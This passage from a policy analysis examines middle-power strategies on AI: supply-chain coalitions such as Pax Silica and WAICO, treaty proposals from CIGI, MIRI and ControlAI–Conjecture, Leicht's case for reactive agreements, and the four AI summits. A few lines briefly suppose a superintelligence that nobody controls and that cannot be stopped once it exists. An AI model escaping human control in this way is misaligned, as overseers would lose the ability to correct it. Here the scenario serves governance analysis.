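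The first-stage threat is closer to present politics, but Forethought concedes that it too is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Leicht thinks the United States should remain the preferred partner even if China mounts a competitive export programme, though he accepts that some countries may do well by playing the two off against each other. For Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, helping China would strengthen the neighbour they want the United States to protect them from, so Washington may not believe they would do it.

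American law is another obstacle, because US "foreign direct product rules" let Washington restrict sales to China of some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The rules do not force companies to supply American customers, so a bloc could withhold equipment from the United States more easily than it could redirect it to China. China may also be an unreliable alternative source of models. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

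### Pax Silica, WAICO and the draft letter

The United States already has a coalition built around the same assets. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models, and by late June 2026 the coalition had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU. France initially opposed the EU's entry. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and that the European Commission does not consider the declaration legally binding.

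Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica by June, but signing did not protect any member's access to frontier models that month. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, later defended the restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...*).

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a further San Francisco Declaration. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on the adoption of advanced AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no clear account of how governments would carry it out or pay for it.

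China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), had 29 founding members when Xi Jinping launched it in July 2026 and 38 members by mid-August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. It has uranium that Washington wants, accounting for about 40% of the world's mined supply and 28% of deliveries to American civilian reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

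In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement". In it, officials warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department intended to send it. A week later the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position, and by early December there was no public report that it had sent the letter.

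The draft was obviously aimed at WAICO, but it did not mention China. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power coalition with no connection to China. If the US government read it that way, Japan or the Netherlands might have to choose between Pax Silica and a bargaining bloc of their own.

### When the leverage matters most

The value of an access deal depends on how AI develops. In their October 2026 paper for Carnegie, Winter-Levy and his colleagues define four scenarios by the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call the scenarios "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

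In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More compute produces much better models, the leading labs stop competitors from copying theirs, and export controls help the United States stay ahead in chips. The US government can then restrict access to the best systems and has strong security reasons to do so. The paper finds that chokepoints are useful in almost every future, but most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

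If the premium is small, guaranteed access to the best model is worth much less, because open-weight models can do most of the same work, though countries would still need chips to run them. If the premium is large but progress is slow, governments have time to negotiate and to see whether the other side keeps its promises. Fast progress makes it more urgent to use leverage but also harder, since a lithography embargo might take effect only after the United States had gained a decisive lead. This supports Leicht's advice to trade early.

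It also casts doubt on his hope of strengthening a useful sector within months. The Carnegie paper's example of a successful bet is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Countries that already hold a chokepoint can bargain now, but others may not have time to build one if events move quickly.

In his July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Leicht argued that whether a country can bargain without choosing sides depends on what the superpowers want from AI. If both treat it as a weapon, middle powers must pick a patron and prove that they can protect its secrets. If both treat it as a product, like oil, middle powers can buy from either as long as they earn enough to pay. The hardest case is a split, in which the United States guards its models and China offers cheaper ones freely. A country that chooses China could then lack capabilities that later become essential to its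 security.

The events of 2026 look most like the split, though an incomplete one. Washington restricted its best models for only a few weeks, and Beijing may restrict some of its own. Neutrality may also last longer in software than in hardware. García-Herrero argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) that governments can fence off hardware supply chains, but that software crosses the boundary too easily for a complete break. A country can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips today, but it would find the chips much harder to replace than the model.

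## Setting international rules: treaty proposals and the record of the AI summits

Middle powers can also pool their diplomatic weight by agreeing on rules for dangerous AI among themselves and then trying to bring in the United States and China. Such a coalition can start without data centres or control over chip production, but it achieves little unless both countries eventually comply.

### The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

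*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for international AI rules. It was written for the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The UN climate convention works this way.

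The AI convention would aim to share the benefits of advanced AI, reduce its global risks, and give all countries a legitimate part in decisions about it. Each protocol would cover one subject, such as access, military use or the concentration of power. States could sign the convention quickly, and a dispute over one protocol would not delay the others.

The paper puts a protocol on safety first. Its reasons are that the harm could be catastrophic, that it might be only a few years away, and that even rivals want to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

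| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international regulation |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

Slightly confusingly, a "tolerable" system is more dangerous than a "manageable" one. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps by comparison with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists would estimate how much risk a given system poses, and if their estimates differed, regulators would use the most cautious one.

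Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods for making these estimates are still at a very early stage. Under the cautious rule, this uncertainty would probably push many frontier models into the upper tiers. Developers would then have equally strong reasons to improve the science of testing and to lobby against the treaty.

A core group of states could adopt the safety protocol first. The protocol would eventually have to cover every country, because a single state outside it could build the system that the others had banned. Until then, members might have to keep computing power and other inputs away from outsiders.

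If the core group included only middle powers, the top two tiers would restrict nobody at first, since no member would have a frontier developer. The licensing tier would matter sooner because it applies to users as well as developers, so members could refuse to license an American or Chinese model that no outside body had tested.

The shared model in the Oxford blueprint is meant to give its owners weight in negotiations. CIGI's joint laboratory would instead end competition over the most dangerous systems by being the only place allowed to build them. If middle powers built a frontier laboratory before the United States and China had agreed to stop building these systems, it would be another competitor.

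### From a universal treaty to a coalition of the willing

The CIGI initiative has since focused more on what other countries can do while the superpowers refuse to cooperate. In March 2025 it held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives worked through five possible futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. In the other four, AI comes close to human ability, rival companies or states control superintelligent systems, one actor controls the only such system, or nobody controls it.

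The report that followed in 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends cooperation among all governments with authority over the leading AI companies. If those governments are unwilling for now, it recommends that others build the foundations of agreements that the unwilling governments could join later. It argues for starting before there is much political support, because a shock can suddenly make unthinkable policies acceptable. Its examples are the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

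The report also gives a reason why citizens of a superpower might want international control. A leader who commanded both the army and the only superintelligence could probably override courts and legislatures. If rival military powers controlled the system jointly, they could threaten to retaliate against any of them that tried to seize it. This is a serious argument, but a government that accepted it would have to give up its greatest advantage to guard against its own successors.

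Cass-Beggs later made the case for middle powers more directly in a Toronto talk, Trajectory Labs' *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*. The notice for the talk describes arguments for a coalition of "willing middle powers and others" and presents Canada as a possible leader. The idea has some support in the Canadian parliament. MPs from several parties and some senators endorsed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence.

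### Forcing the superpowers to join

ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, have drafted an agreement that would put pressure on the superpowers from the start. It complements a different kind of treaty, of which the best example is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, envisages a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. The ControlAI–Conjecture draft would take over verification rules like MIRI's and add a way to make reluctant states accept them:

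1. Any state can sign, but the agreement takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a state outside the agreement crosses set red lines in AI research, all members raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
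4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The threshold protects early signatories from taking on heavy burdens while the group is too small to matter. It also determines which countries have to join. By rough current figures, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30% of world GDP but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would meet both the GDP and population requirements without any other members. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

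Each new member would make it more expensive to stay outside. The designers hope that one superpower would eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too. They also think the pressure must begin early, because a government that expects to win a decisive advantage within a few years may accept almost any economic loss to get it.

The coalition's pressure works best while superintelligence still seems distant to Washington and Beijing, but middle-power governments also have the least reason to make sacrifices then. If they restricted AI imports, members would immediately lose much of the access that Washington took away in June 2026, leaving them mainly with open-weight models they had already downloaded.

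Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the draft is honest about what stopping a superpower would take, but thinks those requirements show that the plan cannot work. Members would have no way to back down, and each could gain a great deal by defecting for a bilateral deal of the kind that Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes. The draft's designers acknowledge this problem and suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but they ultimately rely on governments truly believing that superintelligence would destroy them or their independence.

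The threat of force is even harder to believe. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that leaders might hesitate to enforce limits on AI, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably act against others too. This reasoning fits the United States and China better than middle powers, which have no frontier developers to restrain. Middle powers give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so the promise is weak evidence of what they would risk. Several of the most likely members also depend on American troops or nuclear weapons for their defence.

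MIRI's *The Coalition* answers such doubts by arguing that bitter rivals cooperate when a threat is serious enough. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State. But in those cases the partners already agreed on the enemy. Middle powers would be acting against the states they most needed to persuade, and the United States would see its allies' actions as a trade war long before it saw them as a common defence against AI.

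An independent bloc could also make the agreement it wants harder to reach. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China could plausibly make a deal and each bring in its own allies. That becomes harder if those allies no longer follow either country.

### Leicht's case for reacting instead

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025), Leicht rejected nearly all attempts to settle international rules before advanced AI arrives. He argued that the major states don't want an agreement the others could accept, and that the designers of these attempts mistakenly treat the matter as a coordination problem, as if the right formula could satisfy everyone.

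The United States can regulate its own companies alone. It may want allies for export controls or military bases, but not for AI rules. Other countries would hesitate to join a Chinese initiative for fear of losing American chips and models. Verification would require both superpowers to reveal secrets about their best systems. Leicht thinks that middle powers know less about AI than the governments they hope to constrain, and that those governments may suspect them of using safety as an excuse to catch up.

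Second, he argues that governments keep revising their view of how important AI is, and each revision can undo a compromise. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became a matter of economic strategy, senior politicians reopened what their officials had agreed, and the law nearly failed. An international treaty would take longer to negotiate, so governments would probably revise their views several times during the talks.

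Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements after something has gone wrong, such as a major AI-assisted attack or an arms race that has become too expensive. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants experts to prepare short, modular texts that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting, and to help likely mediators such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India understand AI beforehand. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) reached much the same conclusion a year later, finding cooperation "near impossible" for now and advising states to prepare for a crisis.

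The best reply is that some crises leave nobody able to react. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence once it existed. Reactive agreements suit cyberattacks, arms races and other harms that governments can survive and learn from. A reactive agreement on loss of control would have to follow a serious warning short of the disaster itself, and nobody can count on getting one.

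Preparing for a crisis also involves much of the same work as preventing one. The whole framework convention is far too large for Leicht's late-night meeting, but its licensing rules could stand alone. The tiers partly address his worry about timing, because officials could move a system to a different tier without renegotiating the treaty. States would still fight over where to draw the lines between tiers.

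His Iran example supports the opposing view more than he acknowledges. Britain, France and Germany opened talks with Tehran in 2003, years before the United States became fully involved, so middle powers did groundwork that a superpower later used. But Iran was weaker than the countries it was negotiating with, and the deal needed American sanctions to succeed. It also collapsed after Washington withdrew in 2018.

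In July 2026, at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the Strategic Foresight Group proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks. According to GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), the proposal draws on the Red Cross and the landmine ban in search of a framework that could be in place before a major crisis. The landmine ban is a fair precedent for a treaty led by middle powers, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it.

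### Four summits

Middle powers hosted or co-hosted all four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Each summit produced a declaration, but none was legally binding.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
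| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, the United Kingdom got the United States and China to acknowledge in the same document that frontier AI could be dangerous. The participants also backed a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which is now published regularly and is probably the summits' most lasting result. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

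South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the next summit, in Seoul, where governments made more specific promises, agreeing to develop common thresholds for severe AI risks and to link their national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments. China did not join the ministers' statement, and the governments never produced the common thresholds.

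France, with India as co-host, turned the Paris summit towards investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and von der Leyen announced a €200 billion European fund. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, judged that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that organisations had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city, and that the new scientific report was given only a back room at the summit.

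The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris declaration, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The British government, which had started the summits before France took them over, complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. Middle powers disagreed about the purpose of the summits even without American pressure.

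At the New Delhi summit, India won back American support with a broad declaration and voluntary initiatives. The head of the American delegation said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the country could still support the declaration because it imposed no obligations on the United States.

The network of safety institutes had a similar history. Ten members, including the United States, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Within months, the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one also dropped "safety". In December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has a narrower technical purpose and no authority over the companies whose models its members test.

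The summits show that a middle power can convene the superpowers, but they give no sign that it can constrain them. China avoided the text with the most specific promises on risk, and the United States returned when the text had become undemanding. A policy adviser at a discussion in Ottawa in June 2026 predicted that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, 2026). The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition with enough chips to make such a call matter, but that raises the same problem of expense as the other schemes.

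Binding rules exist elsewhere, but they have gaps. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights is open to countries outside Europe, but each party can decide how it applies to private companies, including frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers these companies directly. Leicht considers the safety chapter of its code of practice an effective tool, but he doubts that the EU would enforce it against a large American developer backed by the US government.

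### Shared standards and testing

A more modest coalition would agree on how to test AI systems and use its members' spending to put those tests into effect. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from February 2026, proposes a partnership between the United Kingdom and Canada with shared procurement, standards and verification for industrial and military AI. The two could begin with a bilateral agreement and later admit allies in Europe and Asia. RUSI argues that near-frontier models are good enough for most purposes, so countries that can deploy them safely will have the advantage.

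Common standards would have practical effects even without a treaty. If hospitals or armed forces in several countries bought only AI systems that had passed the same test, a supplier could test a system once and sell it to all of them. A supplier that refused would lose those contracts but could still build any system it wanted. Common standards are therefore better at making AI reliable for its buyers than at preventing a dangerous training run in another country.

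Testing a closed model also depends on the developer granting access, and the June directive made no exception for official testers abroad. A coalition could make access for testers a condition of large public contracts. Developers would then have a reason to ask Washington to exempt testers, which is a much smaller request than access for a whole economy.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer such networks to a central authority because AI changes too quickly for one body to keep up. A network can also continue working after losing a member. The G7 has used a similar approach since 2023, with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helps to monitor.

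The United Nations offers a larger forum. It planned the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, open to all its members but without power to bind them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), recommended six results, including a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a way to make national rules compatible, and expected them to take several years. Middle powers could use the forum to recruit the populous countries that a treaty coalition would need, but not to bypass the United States or China, which are also members.

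Canada and the EU have moved faster on their own. At their summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, they launched an "Alliance for the Future", which their *Joint Statement* (2026) describes as a common space for prosperity and economic security. They promise reciprocal treatment in selected industries, more resilient supply chains and closer coordination in the G7 and G20. Two weeks earlier, CTV News' *Canada-EU summit to focus on cloud, AI & critical minerals* (2026) reported on a draft that also covered digital security and water bombers.

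The alliance is closer to the industrial cooperation that Brookings recommends than to a treaty on superintelligence. Its two partners produce roughly a fifth of world GDP, about what the ControlAI–Conjecture draft requires, but have only about 6% of the world's population.
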